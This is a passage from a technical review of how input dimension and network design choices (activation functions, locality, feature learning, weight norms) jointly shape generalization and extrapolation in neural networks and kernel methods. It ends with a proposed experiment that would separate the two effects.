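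The linear limit does not always apply to data that fill many dimensions. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) studies inputs that consist of a simple signal plus high-dimensional noise. Their kernel matrix behaves like that of the signal alone, with a slightly different kernel. For a kernel e^(−γD), where D is the squared distance between two inputs, this happens because noise spread over thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount s to every squared distance between different inputs. The noise therefore multiplies the kernel value for each such pair by about the same factor, e^(−γs), which preserves the curved pattern of the signal.

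The effect of high input dimension also depends on the architecture. A fully connected kernel that depends only on angles gives the same predictions if all the images undergo the same rotation in pixel space, even one that mixes every pixel with every other. It therefore has no built-in preference for patterns of neighbouring pixels. The theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues doesn't cover convolutional networks, which do have this preference.

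### What feature learning changes

If a target depends on only five of 3,072 directions, a network whose first layer has learned to respond to those five compares inputs in a five-dimensional space. Cosines between inputs are typically about 0.45 in that space, instead of 0.018 in the full space, so the curvature of the activation function affects predictions again. In the kernel regime, however, the first layer's features continue to respond equally to all directions.

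Ghorbani and colleagues give a proven example in which the target is again a single unit σ(w·x). Under some conditions on σ, gradient descent on a network of one such unit can find w from a number of examples proportional to d·log d, which is about 460 for d = 100. The network's error then shrinks in proportion to (d·log d)/n, where n is the number of examples. For a typical σ, the error of a kernel method instead stays above a fixed level while n is between two neighbouring powers of d. This case favours the network because it has exactly the same form as the target.

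*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) extends the comparison to targets in which a few combinations of the inputs feed into further nonlinear steps. In its main example, a two-layer network learns these combinations from about d^1.5 examples, which reduces the effective dimension from d to √d. Fitting a polynomial of degree k then takes about (√d)ᵏ examples instead of dᵏ. For d = 10,000, finding the combinations takes on the order of a million examples, and a cubic fit in the remaining 100 dimensions takes about another million. A kernel method would need about 10¹². A third layer can reduce the effective dimension again.

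## Can these effects be separated from the curse of dimensionality?

These effects can be only partly separated from the curse of dimensionality. The evidence supports the claim that design choices matter even with a single input variable, where there is no curse, and among networks that all receive the same high-dimensional input. It contradicts the stronger claim that their effects have the same size and direction in every dimension.

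### One input is enough

With one input, a thousand examples cover the interval from −1 to 1 at a spacing of 0.002, so lack of coverage can't be the problem. Design choices still determine a network's outputs outside the interval. The settling building and the x² example each have a single input, and in both cases ReLU and tanh networks that fitted the data closely gave very different outputs outside the range of that data.

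One-dimensional experiments can't show how strong these effects are for photographs or text. For that, we need comparisons in high dimension.

### Comparisons at a fixed dimension

If two networks receive the same inputs, a difference between them can't come from dimension alone. On MNIST, where every image has 784 pixels, Melamed and colleagues varied only the scale of the first layer's initial weights, which changed how easily displacements off the training subspace made the network misclassify images.

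Some design choices have only a small effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one on 10,000 images, sorted into two groups of classes. The convolutional network had an error rate of 2.3% on MNIST and 32.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1% and 34.1% for the fully connected network. On pictures of clothing, the two error rates were practically equal. In their random networks with seven binary inputs, the functions became more complex as the number of hidden layers rose from zero to two, then shifted back towards simple ones at five and eight layers.

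*Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) gives the clearest theoretical case, using kernel methods modelled on simple convolutional networks. The target is a sum of functions that each depend on a patch of t neighbouring inputs, and the learner assumes patches of size s. The test error falls as P^(−β), where P is the number of training examples. If t is no larger than s, β depends on s and on the smoothness of the target, but not on the input dimension.

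For a fairly rough target, β is 1/s, so halving the error takes 2^s times as many examples. That is 8 times as many for patches of three inputs (s = 3) and about a billion times as many for a fully connected learner with 30 inputs (s = 30). Using the same function for every patch, as convolutional networks do, doesn't change β, so the gain comes from the local connections.

Favero and colleagues derived β with heuristic methods from physics and confirmed it in simulations. They also proved a similar result for a version with a penalty on large weights, under an additional assumption. The theory covers only test inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't show that local connections help far from the data. Within that limit, a design choice can remove the curse at a fixed dimension if the target is local. This supports the claim that design matters in high dimension, but it also means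 that the curse depends on the design as well as the data.

### Effects that change with dimension

These effects depend on the number of inputs, even in very simple networks. The ReLU network and the sine network with small weights from the previous section behave completely differently with one input, but both come close to linear regression when they have thousands of inputs and about as many training examples.

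That applies to new inputs of the usual length. Suppose the new input is three times as long and both networks start from an output of zero. In the ReLU network, the input's similarity to every training input triples, and so does the output. In the sine network, the totals inside the units spread over about a full wave, so the units' contributions largely cancel. The kernel formula multiplies each similarity by 3e^(−4) ≈ 0.055, so the output falls to about a twentieth of its value at the usual length. High dimension therefore removes most of the difference between the two activation functions for inputs of the usual length, but not for longer ones.

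Other results also depend on dimension, though not always for the reason that first suggests itself.

**Unbounded outputs.** The proof by Ziomek and colleagues uses training sets in which every two inputs form an acute angle, and they note that such sets become improbable in high dimension. Ten inputs drawn symmetrically around zero all have the same sign with probability 1/512 in one dimension. In very high dimension, each of the 45 pairs forms an acute angle about half the time, almost independently, so the probability is about 2^(−45), or 3 in 100 trillion. But raw images meet the condition in any dimension, so the effect of dimension depends on whether the data are centred.

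**Reverting to a constant.** Kang and colleagues claim that outputs tend towards the optimal constant solution, but they make this claim only for high-dimensional inputs. Their explanation relies on unfamiliar features that the trained weights barely respond to. A single number can only get larger or smaller, whereas an image can also show something new. Dimension therefore matters partly because it allows inputs to differ from the training data in more than size.

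For the infinitely deep classifiers of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the best activation function depends on the dimension d of the data. In their construction, its squared linear coefficient is 2^(−d/2), which is 1/2 for d = 2 and 1/32 for d = 10. The function for d = 2 weights training examples by 1/(distance)². In ten dimensions, distant examples outnumber near ones so heavily that this function would give the examples at distances between 0.2 and 0.4 a total of 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of those between 0.1 and 0.2. With the best function for d = 10, the two groups have equal weight.

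A method overfits harmlessly if it reproduces noisy training answers exactly but still approaches the best possible predictions as the data grow. Rakhlin and Zhai (2019) prove in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that the Laplace kernel can't do this in any fixed dimension. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove the same for infinitely wide ReLU networks in *Mind the spikes*, but also show that adding small, rapid fluctuations to the activation function makes harmless overfitting possible. An activation function can therefore be unsuitable for noisy data in low dimension and adequate in high dimension. These results, like those on infinitely deep classifiers, concern ordinary test inputs, not inputs far from the training data.

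### Is the curse itself a shortage of inductive bias?

So far, dimension and design have appeared as two interacting causes. Another view is that the curse of dimensionality is what happens when a learning method has too little inductive bias for the number of dimensions.

#### Counting the functions a kernel prefers

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue for this view with a Gaussian kernel, under which inputs are similar if they are within a distance λ of each other. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains aᵈ regions of width λ, where a = 1/λ. The output is roughly constant within each region and almost independent between regions. If the output is 0 or 1, there are 2^(aᵈ) ways to assign outputs to the regions, and the kernel makes none of them more likely than the others.

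For λ = ½, two dimensions give 4 regions and 16 functions. Ten dimensions give 1,024 regions and 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, each with a probability of about 2^(−1024). With this probability, their error bound guarantees an error of at most 10%, at 95% confidence, after about 7,000 examples. In 100 dimensions, the same guarantee requires about 8 × 10³⁰ examples.

An error bound only shows that enough bias leads to good predictions. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave the converse, that good predictions require enough bias, to future work. The converse holds in this simplified picture, because the method labels any region without a training example arbitrarily and is wrong there half the time.

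The argument depends on holding λ fixed while d grows. In a 100-dimensional cube, two random points are typically about 4 apart, so with λ = ½ every training example is isolated. Someone using this kernel would normally choose a larger λ. With λ = 4, the formula gives fewer than one region, and the argument no longer applies. The kernel is then strongly biased towards nearly linear functions, which suits only some targets, but it can learn a linear target from a number of examples proportional to d. The argument also assumes that the data fill the cube. If they lie on a surface of lower intrinsic dimension, the number of regions that matter grows with that dimension instead.

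#### Measuring the missing bias in bits

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) quantifies the inductive bias a task requires. The measure considers all the functions in a large space that fit the training data. The required inductive bias is −log₂ of the fraction of these functions whose test error is also below a chosen level. If that fraction is 1 in 1,024, the training method has to supply 10 bits.

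To estimate the share, they assume that the data for each class lie on a sphere of intrinsic dimension m, and they allow every function made of waves up to a maximum frequency M. This frequency is the circumference of the sphere divided by the smallest distance that the function has to resolve. With C classes, n training examples and E permitted waves, the result has the form

required bits ≈ (2C²E − nC) · B.

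The bracket is the number of coefficients that the training data do not determine, and B is the number of bits needed to specify each one accurately enough. For large M, E grows as Mᵐ, which is exponential in the intrinsic dimension m, but each training example reduces the number of undetermined coefficients by only C. The estimates of m are 14 for MNIST, 27 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet, which correspond to requirements of about 10¹⁶, 3 × 10³² and 10⁴¹ bits.

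These numbers mainly measure the size of the function space chosen for the search, and they depend little on how hard the target itself is. Boopathy and colleagues kept the function space fixed and replaced every ImageNet label with zero, or with the output of a random function from that space, and the requirement stayed the same. The zero function is only one of an enormous number of candidates in that space, even though predicting zero is trivial for a network whose output starts at zero.

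The exponential growth also depends on M being large enough compared with m. For a fixed M of 10, the formula for E gives 100 waves for m = 2, 14,688 for m = 14, 1,274 for m = 48 and only one, the constant function, beyond m = 100. On a high-dimensional sphere even a linear function counts as a high-frequency wave, so the frequency limit excludes it once m is large enough. Like the argument about the Gaussian kernel, the exponential result requires a target that could vary on a fine scale in every direction.

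The underlying theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't show that a task needs this much bias. It also requires a smoothness condition that ReLU networks may violate, as Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge. The final formula approximates the set of fitting functions by a flat disc. The theorem allows test data far from the training data, but the formula assumes that both come from the same distribution.

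Their combined tasks show more clearly what an architecture can contribute. Labelling both digits in a pair of MNIST images needs at least 10²⁶ bits, compared with 10¹⁶ for a single image. The space for pairs includes functions in which the first digit's label depends on the second image. A network that processes the two images separately excludes all of these functions before training, much as local connections do in the theory of Favero and colleagues.

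#### Direct estimates are far smaller

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, estimate the share of successful functions by sampling functions that fit the training data, fitting a bell-like curve to their test errors and calculating how much of the curve lies below the target error. One set of functions came from a Gaussian kernel and the other from nine-layer fully connected ReLU networks trained from different random starts.

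| Task | Upper bound from 2023 | Kernel functions | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ bits | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 × 10³² bits | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| Omniglot | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ bits | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

In Omniglot, the network has to recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. The 2023 version had 20 classes and the 2024 version had five, so the Omniglot row is only a rough comparison.

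The upper bound rises by 16 orders of magnitude from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but the kernel estimate rises by only 4%. The tasks are in the same order in every column, but the kernel estimates do not grow exponentially. The requirement for trained networks rises more steeply than the kernel estimate, but the tasks differ in more than dimension. For example, Boopathy and colleagues suggest that plain networks lack the analogical structure that Omniglot requires.

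The direct estimates rely on the fitted curve being right far beyond the observed errors, because no sample comes close to an event with a probability of 2^(−2568). The kernel sampling also stopped before full convergence, and some of the sampled functions may not fit the training data exactly.

The view that the curse of dimensionality is a shortage of inductive bias is right in one respect. The number of examples a task needs depends on the set of candidate functions, and inductive bias restricts that set. But bias can also be lacking when there is only one input and no curse. For example, the functions x and x + c·max(0, x − 1), with c ≠ 0, are identical for x ≤ 1, so data from that range cannot distinguish them. With more dimensions, the data usually leave more of the function undetermined, and the network's design influences how those parts are filled in.

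### A bias that need not find simple structure

Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford show in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* that when a high-dimensional target depends on only one direction, a general preference for small weights can fail to find it. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose input weights have length 1, the *R-norm* of a function is essentially the smallest sum of absolute output weights that can represent it, not counting any linear part. Weight decay in such a network favours functions with a small R-norm.

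Their example is parity, the product of d inputs that are each 1 or −1. The product depends only on how many inputs are −1, and therefore only on the sum of the inputs. A zigzag function of that sum fits all 2ᵈ examples while varying in a single direction. It needs about d teeth, each contributing order √d to the R-norm, so its R-norm is of order d^(3/2).

A fit that uses many directions can have a smaller R-norm. For a list w of signs, take a zigzag along w with only about √d teeth. It gives the correct parity for inputs whose product w·x is at most about √d in size, and zero for the others. By symmetry, every input gets a correct answer from the same share of all possible w, and this share doesn't shrink towards zero as d grows. Averaging over all w and dividing by the share therefore gives the exact parity for every input. The resulting R-norm is only of order √d × √d = d. Ardeshir and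 colleagues prove that no fit can have an R-norm of lower order, so for large d the function with the smallest R-norm must vary in several directions.

The preference for a small R-norm also increases the number of examples needed to learn parity. With a random sample much smaller than d²/√(log d), there is at least an even chance that every fit with the smallest R-norm is about as bad as predicting zero. Other methods can learn parity exactly from a number of examples proportional to d. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, this means thousands of examples instead of a hundred.

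This effect also changes with dimension. With one input, every function varies in a single direction, so the conflict can't arise, and the R-norm advantage of the many-directional fit grows as √d. The two fits agree on every training example but differ between those examples. The result applies to functions with the smallest possible R-norm, though, and gradient descent may stop at a different function.

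### When extra dimensions do less harm

The September 2026 paper *Into the danger zone* describes conditions under which extrapolation loses less in high dimensions than in low ones. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and test inputs may lie anywhere in a larger box, up to ωᵢ in coordinate i. The target functions are *holomorphic*, meaning smooth enough to extend to complex numbers and equal their power series near every point.

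With one input, polynomials can extrapolate such a target with an error that shrinks exponentially as their degree n rises, if the target is smooth enough. But errors in the data can grow by a factor of up to about n(ω + √(ω² − 1))ⁿ, which is roughly five million for ω = 2 and n = 10. Limiting this factor requires a much lower degree, and the error then shrinks only as a power of the effort instead of exponentially.

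With very many input variables, the error shrinks only as a power of the number of examples even inside the training box, so stable extrapolation need not slow this decrease further. The paper calls this a "blessing of high dimensionality" because extrapolation is less of a disadvantage relative to prediction inside the box, although the error itself need not be lower than with one input variable.

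The theorem says how large the box may be. Let s measure the smoothness of the target over all coordinates together. In a case where the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(number of examples), the same rate holds in a box with equal sides up to

ω = ½(q + 1/q), with q = (1 + s)^(1/3).

The box can be only 2.7% larger than the training box for s = 1, 25% larger for s = 7, and a little more than twice as large for s = 63.

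The blessing depends on most coordinates having little influence. In the theory, s is inversely proportional to the sum of the coordinates' contributions to roughness. If a target with one input has s = 7, a target that is just as rough in each of 100 inputs has s = 0.07, and the permitted extension shrinks from 25% to about 0.03%. Extrapolation may still work there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each coordinate matters less than the one before, inputs can move progressively further out along the later ones. In one example, coordinate 1 must stay within its training range, while coordinate 100 may reach ten times that range.

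The guarantee covers tanh networks whose hidden weights are restricted to values that make the networks imitate polynomials, and these networks perform no better than the polynomials they imitate. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best fit. It does not cover ordinary tanh networks, which level off far from the data. In an experiment with a standard fully connected network and a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the error outside the training range kept falling as the amount of data grew, though more slowly than the error inside it.

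### An experiment that would decide

Most studies change dimension along with the dataset, the target and the kind of distance. An experiment could separate these factors by starting with a few hidden variables, say 2, 4 or 8, whose number sets the intrinsic dimension. A fixed map would turn them into 16, 128 or 1,024 input coordinates. With a flat map, the hull dimension equals the intrinsic dimension, and with a curved one it can be larger. The target would depend on the same two hidden variables throughout, so that it doesn't become harder as the dimension grows.

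The test inputs would be far away in three separate ways:

- **Scale.** All the hidden variables are three times as large as in training.
- **Unused directions.** The input moves off the surface that contains the training data, while the correct answer stays the same.
- **New combinations.** Only one hidden variable differs from zero in each training example, but several do in the test.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies the last of these, for example to predict the effects of drug combinations from tests of single drugs. With d drugs, the training data cover only d lines, while the number of possible combinations is close to 2ᵈ. The paper proves that a model can still predict the combinations if random noise enters its nonlinear functions along with the inputs and its output always rises or always falls with the noise.

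Their result also depends heavily on the assumed form of the model. Suppose the true process is e^(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where ε is noise. The process (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) − 1)·e^ε gives the same data whenever x₁ or x₂ is zero, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the typical value is 7.4 for the first and 4.4 for the second. Šola and colleagues exclude the second process because their theory requires every interaction term to combine at least two inputs. A number of examples proportional to d can be enough if the assumed form is right, but no amount of single-drug data would reveal that it was wrong.

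The experiment would train networks of every design for each combination of dimensions and distance. Three activation functions, three starting scales, two depths, and layer normalisation on or off give 36 designs. With three ambient dimensions, three intrinsic dimensions, three kinds of distance and ten random seeds, the flat map would require 9,720 small networks. Delétang and colleagues trained more than twice as many for their study of longer strings.

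Standard initial weights get smaller and input vectors get longer as the input dimension grows, so experiments need to hold both scales fixed. Each comparison should also be run twice, once with the same number of training examples in every dimension and once with the number adjusted until ordinary test errors match. Otherwise, a larger error far from the training data might only reflect a worse fit near it.

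The *interaction* is how much the effect of a design choice changes with dimension. Suppose ReLU networks have four times the error of tanh networks at intrinsic dimension 2. If the ratio is still four at dimension 8, there is no interaction. If it is one half, the effect has reversed. Ratios should be compared on a logarithmic scale, because errors far from the data can differ by orders of magnitude. An interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is about twice that of a single average. If the error typically varies by a factor of two between seeds, ten seeds per setting give an estimate of the interaction that is accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5.

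The calculation for ReLU and sine networks predicts that, in very wide networks with many inputs that vary about equally, changing the activation function will matter little at the training scale but a great deal at three times that scale. The interaction between activation function and dimension would then depend on the kind of distance.

Published studies each cover part of this design:

| Study | Dimensions varied | Kind of distance | Design choices varied |
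|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | number of inputs, from 1 to 32 | larger scale, missing directions | activation function, depth, width |
| He, Tsai and Ward | number of unused inputs | unused directions | starting scale, depth, weight decay |
| Balestriero and colleagues | ambient, intrinsic and hull separately | outside the hull | none, since the simulations involved no predictions |
| Favero and colleagues | number of inputs, patch size | none | local connections, shared weights |
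| Boopathy and colleagues (2023) | intrinsic | none | none, since they evaluated a formula |

None of these studies varies ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension, distance and design independently. The experiments of Xu and colleagues would be the easiest to extend, because they already test several activation functions with different numbers of inputs. Embedding their 1, 2 or 8 inputs in more coordinates would separate intrinsic from ambient dimension without changing the targets.
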